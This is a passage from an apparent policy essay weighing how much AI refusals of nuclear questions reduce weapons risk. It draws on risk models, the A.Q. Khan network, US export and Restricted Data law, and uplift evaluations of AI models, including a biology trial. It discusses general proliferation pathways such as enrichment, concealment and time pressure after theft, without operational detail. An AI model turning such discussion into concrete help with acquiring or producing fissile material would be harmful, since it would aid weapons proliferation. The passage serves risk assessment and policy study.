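Material is far less binding in Bunn's example than in the invented one. In Bunn's example, the chance of getting material could rise at most fivefold, and the chance of making a weapon at most two and a half times. If AI models raised the chance of making a weapon by a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.5 in Bunn's example, the ten-year risk would rise from 29 to about 35 per cent. In the invented example, the same improvement, from 0.2 to 0.25, would raise the risk from about 0.2 to 0.25 per cent.

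The two increases are proportionally the same, but in absolute terms the first is more than a hundred times the second. The benefit of withholding weaponization knowledge is proportional to the number of attempts and to the chance that an attempt obtains fissile material. So the less secure people think this material is, the more reason they have to care about refusals. The experts who stress the importance of material are often the ones who think it is too easy to steal, which is slightly awkward for both sides.

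Bunn invited readers to substitute their own values. He thought that getting a 1 per cent chance over ten years, the estimate some analysts preferred, would require assuming lower chances of success or fewer attempts.

### Whether easier answers mean more attempts

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed number of attempts. Bunn thinks the number probably depends on how likely groups think they are to succeed, since many are opportunistic. In one of his calculations, better security halves the chance that a theft succeeds and cuts the chance of a black-market purchase by 40 per cent. He assumes that groups would then try 20 per cent less often. The ten-year risk falls from 29 to 14 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent if the number of attempts had not dropped.

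Knowledge could have the opposite effect through the same mechanism. A group that thought bomb-building was beyond it might try to get material after a model explained the subject. Even wrong answers could have this effect if they made the group more confident. Bunn counted three to six known attempts to acquire a weapon or material in the fifteen years before 2006, so a few more would be a large proportional increase.

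However, people whom a chatbot has talked into a nuclear plot are likely to be bad at it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that easier answers added one attempt every two years, but that each new attempt had only a 0.0002 chance of getting material and a 0.05 chance of making it work. Attempts would rise by half, but the risk would rise by only 2.5 per cent. Hoaxes and bungled plots would be much more likely than an explosion. Bunn mentions many past efforts to sell worthless items as bomb material, and an inexperienced group would be easily fooled by swindlers and by police posing as sellers. Hoaxes and failed plots still do harm, but preventing them is less valuable than preventing a nuclear explosion.

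Refusals might also encourage attempts. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues cite the example of al Qaeda, which started its biological programme in response to American public concern about bioterrorism. Bluntly refusing to answer an ordinary physics question could send a similar signal, though people probably already know that nuclear weapons are powerful.

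### The time between a theft and a bomb

Another reply is that a model could save a group time. A government that discovers a theft of HEU will search for it intensely, so the group may have little time to finish its device. Bunn offers this as one possible reason why terrorists have not openly raided a nuclear site. *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2008) cites a scenario by Zimmerman and Lewis in which 19 people work for roughly a year, although Bunn thinks some crude bombs would probably take less. Saving such a group several months could make a real difference, even if every fact the model supplied was public.

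How much a group gains by finishing sooner depends on how likely investigators are to find it each month. If that likelihood were 20 per cent, the group would have about a 7 per cent chance of staying hidden for twelve months (0.8¹²) and a 26 per cent chance of staying hidden for six (0.8⁶), so cutting the work from twelve months to six would nearly quadruple its chances. If the likelihood were only 2 per cent, the same cut would raise the group's chances from about 78 to 89 per cent.

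This is a better argument for refusals than the one about secrecy, because it doesn't depend on the information being secret. But it assumes that the group learns what it needs after the theft, although it could have spent years in a library beforehand. It also assumes that much of the delay comes from missing information, rather than from practical work that a text answer can't speed up. And many thefts might not put the group under time pressure. Bunn says that material which has left a site "could be anywhere", and an insider may remove it without anyone noticing for some time. The argument is therefore strongest for an unprepared group that seizes material openly or unexpectedly, which is probably not the group most likely to succeed.

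### Layered defence

Nuclear engineers are trained not to rely on one barrier, a principle called defence in depth that other industries have adopted. *Maintenance and inspection as risk factors in helicopter accidents* sets out its main requirements: there should be several barriers of different kinds, including organisational ones, and safety should not depend on any single one. The Frontier Model Forum describes how nuclear sites apply the principle to theft and sabotage, with independent physical and computer defences around each target.

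Supporters of refusals can argue that knowledge should be a barrier too, because someone may one day obtain fissile material. Refusals have the advantage of failing for different reasons than the guards who protect that material. A bribed employee can defeat the guards at a site without making an AI model more likely to help.

However, the value of an extra layer depends on the share of attackers it stops after they have passed the others. In the invented example, if refusals stopped one in twenty of the plots that would otherwise have succeeded, the risk would fall from 0.0002 to 0.00019 a year. If every such group could use a library or a model without protections instead, refusals would stop nobody. Defence in depth also sets no limit on the number of layers. One could use it to justify closing physics departments, so it can't replace an estimate of what a particular refusal prevents and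 what harm it does.

The principle makes a stronger case for refusing help with theft, because a model that helped a group choose a poorly guarded site, plan the theft and build the device would weaken several layers of defence at once. Layers that can all fail for the same reason give less protection than layers that fail independently.

### Knowledge that no one can take back

A developer that refuses too much can relax its rules later, but nobody can recall information once it has spread. This asymmetry favours withholding an answer when the developer is unsure how dangerous it is. Lewis and colleagues likewise treat uncertainty about a hazard as usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard has larger consequences than overestimating it. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, a paper on biological research, warns that a single well-meaning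 scientist can irretrievably release a dangerous technical detail. It adds that each citation of an already public hazard makes that hazard more accessible.

Bostrom's terms help separate the cases. He calls specific dangerous details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, a data hazard. A general idea that creates risk even without details, such as using fission to make a bomb, is an idea hazard. Pointing people towards information that is already public can create an attention hazard. He argues that discussing a public idea can still do further harm, because an adversary has countless options and benefits from learning which are the most promising.

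The idea of nuclear weapons has been public since 1945, and much of the basic science has been in textbooks for decades, so a refusal cannot make any of it secret again. The attention hazard is also small, since a group that asks how to build a nuclear bomb has already thought of building one. The remaining hazard comes from details that are not yet public, or that a model might work out by combining scattered sources. An answer to one user is less permanent than a publication, unless the user posts it or the developer has released the model's weights. Bostrom says that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because ignorance has dangers too.

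The biological comparison is also imperfect because the paper on pandemics concerns technologies that one person could use to cause mass harm, whereas a person with a bomb design still needs fissile material. That makes releasing the design less dangerous today, but the release can't be undone, and the material may become less secure. If a state with a large stockpile collapsed in twenty years and the chance of getting material rose from 0.001 to 0.01, each improvement in the chance of making a device work would add ten times as much risk as it does now. A developer deciding whether to release new weaponization detail should therefore consider how well governments will guard their material in future, as well as today. This doesn't apply to facts that any university library already holds, since those are already public.

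## Knowledge of how to produce fissile material

The argument for loosening refusals relies on the idea that knowledge cannot replace fissile material. Knowledge of how to produce the material is an exception. If material is the binding barrier, a model that helped a government enrich uranium or separate plutonium would weaken that barrier. People who accept this premise therefore have more reason to restrict production knowledge than knowledge of bomb design.

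The concern is almost entirely about states, since terrorist groups have no realistic way to make their own fissile material. Help with production would matter less to the nine states that already have nuclear weapons, and to the roughly ten more that Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count as knowing the whole fuel cycle but not having built weapons. It would matter most to a government that wants weapons, or the option to build them, and has some trained engineers but no working plant.

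Such a government can be hard to tell apart from one that only wants electricity, because civil and military programmes overlap. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American study of international control, warned of this in 1946. In the 1970s Victor Gilinsky, a member of the NRC, called energy programmes "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) quotes both warnings but argues that such programmes have rarely led to proliferation.

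### Plants, parts and people

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight. Each centrifuge achieves very little, so a plant needs many of them working together. They spin so fast that small flaws can destroy them, so the plant depends on special metals, precise machining and a steady supply of replacement parts. The main difficulty in reprocessing is radiation. Staff must handle spent fuel by remote control behind thick shielding, and the plant also has to manage the waste.

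Both kinds of plant also need people who can work out why something has gone wrong. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, points out that mistakes in such complex technologies are easy to make and difficult to diagnose. A blueprint rarely helps much with diagnosis, because it leaves out its designers' tacit knowledge and depends on suppliers that the new owner may not have.

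The plants are also harder to hide than weaponization work, which a state can do in small laboratories, as Allison and Herzog point out. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have therefore concentrated on production. Discovery can put the state in serious danger. Russia Matters reports that Matthew Bunn, speaking during the war with Iran, stressed the risk of preventive strikes on states that enrich uranium.

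AI could therefore help a state build a plant or hide one. If it only sped up construction, other governments might still find the site. They would be less likely to find it if AI helped the state make the plant less conspicuous or produce parts it would otherwise import.

### The A.Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel consortium. He later built a network that supplied centrifuge technology, including both plans and components, to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

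Montgomery thinks the network was much less useful than this suggests. Urenco had already abandoned the design that Khan stole. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped a simpler machine in favour of the stolen design, had to change its other enrichment plans to suit it, and came to depend on foreign suppliers. Montgomery cites an estimate by the physicist Scott Kemp that Pakistan's eventual design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed simpler centrifuges themselves.

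Khan's customers had even less to work with. Some of the parts they received were used or broken. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked "the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was poor, but could not test a machine based on a new design until 2009.

The parts also made the network easier to trace. Because the customers' centrifuges used the same components, investigators who found an unusual order knew what to look for elsewhere. American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. In 2003 they tracked parts from the factory to the *BBC China*, the German-owned ship whose interception helped expose the network. North Korea did better than the other customers by choosing a superior Pakistani design and making the parts itself, probably by 2009. Its first nuclear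 test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not bring that test forward.

Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons, and he accepts that centrifuges have added to North Korea's stockpile. Iran began with Khan's design and went on to build up its stock of highly enriched uranium. Nobody knows how far Iran or Libya would have got without Khan.

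Khan's plans were not enough on their own, and importing parts exposed the buyers. An AI model that could explain a design and help engineers diagnose faults would supply some of what the plans lacked. If it also helped a country make the parts at home, the country could avoid leaving the kind of evidence that led investigators to Khan's network.

### US rules on sharing nuclear technology

American law already controls knowledge of how to produce fissile material. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, people need the Secretary of Energy's permission to take part, even indirectly, in producing "special nuclear material", which covers plutonium and enriched uranium, outside the United States. The Department of Energy applies this requirement through its Part 810 regulation, which deals with unclassified technology and assistance, while other rules protect secret weapon designs. The department's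 *Part 810 Conference* page lists documents, electronic transfers and "the transfer of knowledge and expertise" among the things the regulation can cover.

The Secretary has given general permission for transfers of ordinary reactor technology to a list of approved countries. The department added Thailand to the list in May 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Transfers to other countries need case-by-case permission. Help with enrichment, reprocessing, plutonium fuel or heavy water needs specific permission for every country, including close allies. The strictest part of Part 810 is therefore largely about making fissile material, as one would expect if material is the barrier. In 2022 the maximum civil penalty for a violation was $112,131.

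The regulation does not cover public information. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a public reactor tour, which foreign visitors can join if the guides show and tell them only what is generally available to the public.

The Department of Energy does not appear to have said how Part 810 applies to AI models. The exemption for public information suggests that a model could repeat a textbook's account of centrifuges without permission. It is less clear whether the exemption covers an unpublished answer that a model puts together from many public sources. It is also unclear whether a developer makes a transfer when its model answers a foreign user, since the developer may not know the user's nationality or purpose.

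The Commerce Department, which controls exports of "dual-use" goods and technology (those with both civil and military uses), has already restricted access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models because it could not reliably screen users by nationality. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, notes that Commerce treated remote access to a model as a controlled "release", although the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 took the opposite approach to cloud software. A bill before Congress would give Commerce explicit authority over remote access, which suggests that its current authority is doubtful.

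If the Department of Energy took the same view, a developer might need permission before its model gave any foreign user non-public help with enrichment. According to writers for the online journal Just Security, the Commerce and State Department rules suit AI badly because officials designed them for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties. Part 810 has a similar problem, since its two levels of permission depend on knowing where the help is going.

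The law is clearer when a developer knows what its user is doing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Commerce Department's "catch-all" rules prohibit US companies from supporting the development of nuclear weapons, even if none of the technology involved is controlled. A developer that discovered a user was working for a foreign weapons programme would presumably have to stop helping, but most of the time it would not find out.

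Sharing nuclear technology does not always harm nonproliferation. *Supply to Deny* acknowledges studies finding that many forms of assistance make recipients more likely to pursue weapons, but argues that nuclear supply has also strengthened nonproliferation. Montgomery mentions that exports could do this by making the buyer dependent on the seller, or by letting the seller monitor what the buyer does. This defence of nuclear trade does not apply very well to chatbots, because an anonymous user gives the developer no such influence in return.

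### The Allison–Herzog model

Allison and Herzog try to work out how the risk of secret weapons programmes could change as technology improves. They give one index, P, to technology that helps a state build and hide a programme, and another, D, to technology that helps others find it. The gap between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI = P − D

P starts at 20 and D at 50, so detection begins 30 points ahead. P follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because physics and the supply of materials eventually limit what better technology can do. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Ordinary investment raises D by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. Large early investment raises it by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6.

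The chance of detecting a secret attempt depends on the gap:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

This is the paper's Equation 5. The chance is almost 1 when detection is far ahead, 0.55 when detection and evasion are level, and close to 0.10 when evasion is far ahead. Equation 2 has the opposite sign, so programmes would become easier to find as evasion improved, and it does not fit the paper's results. Large early investment also makes detection respond more sharply to the gap between detection and evasion, raising the coefficient from 0.4 to 0.6.

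In the basic version, states begin an average of 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every twenty years. Adding up the attempts that escape detection over a decade gives these expected numbers:

| Growth of evasion technology | Ordinary detection | Large early investment | Ordinary detection, states respond to opportunity | Large early investment, states respond to opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
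| Slow (doubles in 3 years) | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Faster (doubles in 25 months) | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Very fast (doubles in 7 months) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

If the expected number of undetected attempts in the decade is 0.40, the chance of at least one is about 33 per cent (1 − e^−0.40). The chance is 76 per cent if the expected number is 1.44, and 59 per cent if it is 0.90.

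The basic results depend on how many years evasion is ahead of detection. Detectors catch nearly every attempt while they are ahead but only about a tenth once they are well behind, so each year behind adds roughly 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 undetected attempts. With slow growth and ordinary investment, evasion takes the lead after about 6.3 years, and the remaining 3.7 years add about 0.17 undetected attempts. With very fast growth, it takes the lead after 1.1 years, and the remaining 8.9 years add 0.40.

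This also explains why large early investment achieves so little against very fast growth. The investment raises D to 82 at most, while P soon approaches 120, so evasion still overtakes detection after about 1.4 years. With slow growth, P reaches only about 80 by the end of the decade and never overtakes detection. The finding that better detection stops working therefore results largely from assuming a ceiling of 120 for P and upgrades that stop at 82 for D.

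In the last two columns, states make more attempts when evasion has a large lead. The rate starts to climb steeply as the lead approaches 40 points and can reach 0.20 a year, four times its usual level. With very fast growth, investment in detection cuts the expected number from 1.44 to 0.90, almost entirely because the lead shrinks from about 60 points to about 40 and states make fewer attempts. The investment catches few additional programmes, since the chance of detection is close to its minimum of 10 per cent for most of the decade with or without it. Governments might behave like this if they were unsure how good the detectors were, but the paper offers no direct evidence that they do.

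Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to structure analysis, not as a forecast. They say they based the parameters for states' response to opportunity on plausibility rather than precedent. In their tests, raising the strength of that response from 1 to 5, around a standard value of 3, more than doubled the expected number of undetected attempts. The starting values, the ceiling and the size of the detection upgrades are also assumptions.

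The figure of 0.05 attempts a year has somewhat better support. Allison and Herzog assume that each of ten technically advanced states has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret programme in any year. For comparison, they count the secret programmes discovered between 1991 and 2024, excluding those of Iraq and North Korea, which began earlier, and get a rate of about 0.06 a year. That count would miss any programmes that were never discovered.

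The growth rates come from other fields. The 25-month doubling is based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, and on the time between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3. The seven-month doubling is based on how quickly some AI capabilities were improving in 2025. Nobody has measured how fast the ability to hide an enrichment plant is improving, and that rate may be only weakly related to the other two.

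The model's main limitation for an AI developer is that P combines AI with 3D printing, computer-controlled machining and simulation software. The model doesn't separate out AI's share of the increase from 0.17 to 0.40, so it can't be used to estimate how much of that increase a developer could prevent by refusing questions about enrichment. If growth is very fast, Allison and Herzog recommend export controls, limits on model weights and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting the bomb. The model implies that slower growth would help a great deal, since the expected number falls from 1.44 to 0.36 when the doubling time rises from seven months to 25. It doesn't test whether any of these controls would slow growth.

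### Whether states can absorb new technology

Montgomery doubts that new technology changes much. To benefit from it, a state has to obtain it, get it working, fit it into an existing programme and withstand other governments' responses. It may fail because it lacks skilled people or suitable industry, or because it does not want weapons badly enough to persist. Personalist governments seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often, because they run their programmes badly.

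The historical record gives Montgomery's view some support. States transferred sensitive nuclear technology at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success. Governments tightened export controls after secret programmes were discovered. Montgomery expects something similar with newer tools. A state that printed its own centrifuge parts might have to order unusual metal powders, which could alert investigators, and a building full of printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as one full of conventional centrifuges. Heat probably led analysts to Kangson, a secret enrichment site in North Korea.

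Allison and Herzog reply that AI, unlike the hardware in Montgomery's cases, is a general commercial product, so most states probably already have people who use it well, just as Ukraine already had the drone-racing hobbyists who became the core of its military drone operations. They also expect AI to provide some of the tacit knowledge that earlier buyers lacked. This second argument is stronger, though it is still largely a prediction. Using an AI model well is very different from running an enrichment plant, and a government that manages its programme badly will probably continue to do so.

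Montgomery's case is weakest on AI. He mentions that it could speed up the prototyping of centrifuge parts, but he mostly discusses using AI to detect secret programmes. He does not consider whether a model could help engineers work through problems over months, which Khan's incomplete plans could not do. In an earlier paper for CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, he warned that AI and similar technologies can be particularly dangerous because they accelerate innovation itself. He was writing about the military balance between states, but the same effect could help a weapons programme learn faster.

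If Montgomery is broadly right, the governments most eager for help are often the least able to use it, and withholding it from them prevents little. A country with capable industry but no experience of enrichment could gain more, but a general explanation of how centrifuges work would add almost nothing to what its engineers can already read. Help with diagnosing a failing machine, replacing an imported part or concealing a plant would be more useful, and developers have a much better reason to refuse it.

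## What AI models add to public nuclear knowledge

No public study appears to have measured uplift, meaning how much a model helps its users, on a nuclear task, so the estimates of the value of refusals used invented figures for it. Developers have mostly tested their models' knowledge. A model can answer many nuclear physics questions correctly and still give little uplift if its users could have found the same facts elsewhere or can't act on its answers.

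### OpenAI's tests in early 2025

OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, which covers a small reasoning model released in January 2025, contains some of the most detailed public results. Ten nuclear and radiological experts held 123 conversations with a version OpenAI had not trained to refuse, looking for ways it could help someone make a weapon. They rated each conversation Low, Medium, High or Critical.

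The experts rated 61 conversations Low, 54 Medium and 8 High. Reviewers later lowered all eight High ratings to Medium or Low. OpenAI also tested the version with refusals on the prompts from those eight conversations. That version mostly refused, and all its responses were rated Low.

In its biology tests from the same period, OpenAI rated a model Medium if it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, and High if it could meaningfully help novices. If the nuclear experts applied a similar standard, at least 44 per cent of their conversations contained something useful to a specialist, and none contained enough to make a novice dangerous. The experts were searching for dangerous help, so the proportion would be far lower in ordinary conversations. No one checked what the same experts could have found in a library, so the useful information in a conversation rated Medium may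 also have been available elsewhere.

OpenAI concluded that o3-mini "cannot meaningfully assist" in developing nuclear or radiological weapons, as far as it could tell from unclassified information. This conclusion applies to the version with refusals, and the experts' ratings suggest that the refusals partly account for it, so it does not show that the model knew too little to be worth restricting.

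The company also used two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT. One has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, including reactor physics and enrichment, and o3-mini did about as well on it as OpenAI's earlier models o1-preview and o1. The other has 87 harder questions that call for expert or tacit knowledge, and o3-mini did about 10 per cent worse than o1 on those.

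Neither result measures uplift well. A model that picks the right answer from a list might not produce it without the list, which a user with a real problem doesn't have. The harder set also covers sabotage and the theft of medical and industrial radioactive sources, so a single score mixes tasks that need fissile material with others that don't. Multiple-choice questions can only test tacit knowledge that someone has managed to write down, which leaves out much of what MacKenzie and Spinardi meant by the term.

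OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a system closer to what people worry about, because it searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations, so it can gather facts from places a user might never look. OpenAI gave it the same two sets of questions and again concluded that it could not meaningfully assist, with the same caveat about unclassified information. OpenAI also noted that fissile material is hard to get or make, which is a good reason to expect most users to fail but doesn't affect how good the system's answers were.

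Web search makes test scores harder to interpret. OpenAI treats a looked-up answer as contamination because it usually wants to know whether a model can work through a problem. In a test of uplift, which is how much a model helps a person, finding information is part of the help. But people can also search the web themselves, so the score needs to be compared with what a person would achieve with a search engine and no model.

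### Nuclear testing after early 2025

OpenAI soon gave nuclear risk a less prominent place in its rules. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* made "Nuclear and Radiological" a Research Category, a label for areas that could pose severe risks but did not yet meet the company's criteria for closer tracking. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which covers the first models OpenAI released under the new rules, reports the company's decision about risk levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not for nuclear weapons.

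OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, says the company concentrates on other threats because a working nuclear weapon requires considerable, classified expertise as well as fissile material and specialised equipment. It adds that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". OpenAI plans to keep researching the threat with national security officials.

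OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule out that possibility. It can't fully rule out nuclear uplift either, but its threshold for helping novices mentions only known biological and chemical threats, so it has no nuclear threshold to which it can apply the same caution.

For the same threshold, OpenAI measures a model's uplift against the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. The uplift from any one model would usually look smaller compared with today's internet, which includes other companies' models. The 2021 baseline is suited to estimating how much more dangerous AI has made the world, but a developer that wants to know what its own refusals achieve should compare its model with what people could use instead now.

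xAI, which makes the Grok models, did no nuclear tests at all for Grok 4. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) the company gives two reasons for not expecting AI models to help much with nuclear weapons: governments restrict the relevant information, so models are unlikely to train on it, and they monitor and control nuclear materials. xAI told the model to refuse requests about nuclear weapons, but the extra filters it describes are for biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child abuse material. Its reasoning depends on secrecy and on the difficulty of getting material. It doesn't address what a model might add by explaining and combining information that is already public.

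Other results are too general to be useful here. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes an entry, apparently about Google, that reports tests of biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological capabilities. The model was below the company's "alert threshold", which is meant to give early warning of danger. Several of the question sets listed are about biology, and the entry gives one result for all four kinds of weapon, so it doesn't show how the model did on the nuclear questions.

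Anthropic has gone furthest towards the classified testing that OpenAI says is necessary. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the NNSA began probing a Claude model in a top secret environment in April 2024. That work later led to the two organisations' classifier. Anthropic says in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that the sensitivity of the information makes these risks hard for a private firm to evaluate alone.

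The NNSA has to keep some of its knowledge classified, so outsiders cannot properly check its judgement. The arrangement also depends on politics. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology.

### Whether a model can work out what it was never told

xAI's first reason, that models do not train on secrets, is close to Heidy Khlaaf's objection to nuclear classifiers. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as "security theater". Gault (2025), in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, covered the dispute for the magazine WIRED. Oliver Stephenson, a policy analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, takes the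 other side. He thinks that a future model might put together information from scattered scientific papers in a way that matters.

Khlaaf is right that a model can't repeat a document it has never seen. It also can't recall weapons data from tests that only governments have carried out. But a person or a model can sometimes work out a secret independently. Dobson and Selden worked out a credible design from published literature, so leaving secrets out of the training data doesn't by itself guarantee that a model won't do the same.

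Stephenson's worry was mainly about the future, and later progress has made it more plausible. In 2026 developers reported that their models had completed tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, contributed to scientific research and proved new mathematical results, which requires more than repeating training data.

However, mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check many proofs, so a model can discard its failures and try again. No comparable check exists for a weapon design outside a weapons laboratory. Dobson and Selden had an oversight committee of people who knew the answers, which a terrorist group would lack. A model might combine ten papers into something convincing but wrong, and users who needed the model's help would often be unable to tell.

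Even so, Khlaaf's argument is a poor basis for a policy that has to last several years, because it depends on models remaining bad at working things out. Stephenson's argument justifies watching for that ability, but it doesn't show that any current model has it.

The historian Alex Wellerstein ran a narrower test in 2025, asking chatbots to draw diagrams of nuclear bombs. The diagrams contained errors, but this is weak evidence that the models knew little about weapons, because a chatbot might describe a machine correctly and still draw it badly. Image generation also improves quickly, so the errors are even weaker evidence about newer models. A perfect diagram would not prove much either, because a schematic leaves out most of what a builder needs to know.

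### A randomised trial in biology

The best available example of how to measure uplift comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

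The study was stricter than OpenAI's expert conversations in several ways. Participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no instruction in the tasks themselves. The researchers blocked AI models for the internet-only group and turned off safety classifiers for the group with AI access. They chose their main measure of success in advance, and the people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

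| Outcome | AI models and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The main result shows no benefit from the models, but it is based on four successes in one group and five in the other. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that models more than doubled a novice's chances. With a success rate this low, researchers would need more than three times as many participants, roughly 250 in each group, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling (using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level).

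The other findings suggest that AI models helped somewhat. People with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and they finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

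These models had already beaten experts on written biology tests, but their effect on novices in the laboratory was much less impressive, partly because they often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the view that people learn practical skills better by watching than by reading. If the same gap between test scores and practical help exists in nuclear engineering, high scores on multiple-choice questions will overstate what a model adds.

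The trial also gives reason not to rely on users' impressions. The longer people worked with AI models, the less helpful they thought the models were, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. In OpenAI's biology tests of o3-mini, all seven experts who tried the model found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. They may have been right, since experts can spot bad answers more easily, but their opinions don't measure how much the model helped.

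### What a nuclear trial would need

A nuclear version of the trial would need different participants. Undergraduates working alone are a reasonable stand-in for a lone novice with a biology kit, but the hypothetical attackers in the official studies of nuclear terrorism are small teams with some technical training. A trial about terrorists should therefore recruit teams that include physicists, engineers and technicians. A trial about a state's enrichment programme would need experienced engineers, and its results would be weak evidence about terrorists.

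It would also need three groups instead of two. The first would use the internet and a technical library, the second would add a model with its normal protections, and the third would use the same model without them. Comparing the first and third groups would show the most the model could add. Comparing the second and third would show how much of that help the protections prevent, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether its model should refuse. Hong and colleagues did not measure this, because nobody in their trial used a model with its safety classifiers on.

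The researchers could not give participants fissile material or ask them to build a weapon, so they would have to choose harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as finding a fault in an unfamiliar machine or checking a reactor safety calculation. The unprotected model might, for instance, raise the success rate on such tasks from 40 to 50 per cent. In Bunn's example, the same increase in the chance of making a weapon raised the ten-year risk of an attack from 29 to about 35 per cent. Because the test tasks differ from making a weapon, someone would have to judge how much of the measured increase would apply to weapon-making.

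More realistic tasks would need less of that judgement, but they would be more dangerous to run. The US government still withholds most of the Nth Country report, and a modern trial with realistic tasks might also produce documents that its organisers could not publish or even keep. The people best qualified to grade the answers would hold security clearances and could not always explain their grades to the developer.

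Publication would be difficult even if every task were harmless. A detailed breakdown of where the model helped most would be useful to developers, but also to anyone who wanted to misuse it. The organisers could publish only the overall effect and its margin of error, but then outsiders would have to trust that the tasks were well chosen. The models would also be out of date by the time the results appeared. Hong and colleagues, for example, finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026.

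A cheaper study could fill part of the gap without anyone attempting a weapon. In biology, OpenAI asked 46 experts to compare its models' answers with answers written by specialists, and to choose which was more accurate, which was easier to understand and which was easier to carry out. Nuclear engineers could do the same with unclassified questions about reactors and fuel, comparing a model's answers with those of trained people who had only the internet and a library. This would measure the quality of the answers, not what people can do with them, but it would supply the comparison that the 123 expert conversations lacked.

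## Separating nuclear physics from weaponization knowledge

A developer that wants its model to teach reactor physics but not help with bombs has to decide where to draw the line between them. The US government has had the same problem since 1946, when Congress first put information about atomic energy under special legal control.

### Restricted Data

The Part 810 rules on sharing nuclear technology cover unclassified information. Nuclear secrets fall under a stricter category, Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines as all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material, or using that material to produce energy. The only exception, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, is information that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

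Taken literally, the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data covers much of reactor engineering. Universities can teach the subject largely because officials have declassified it. The legal boundary between physics and weaponization therefore depends on decades of official decisions about particular facts. A developer can't work out that boundary from the statute, and some of the guidance on what remains secret is itself classified.

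Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, explain that this "born secret" doctrine covers even information that someone works out without seeing anything classified. The procedures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *10 C.F.R. Subpart B* have therefore applied to anyone who "might generate" such information, as well as to government agencies and people with authorised access.

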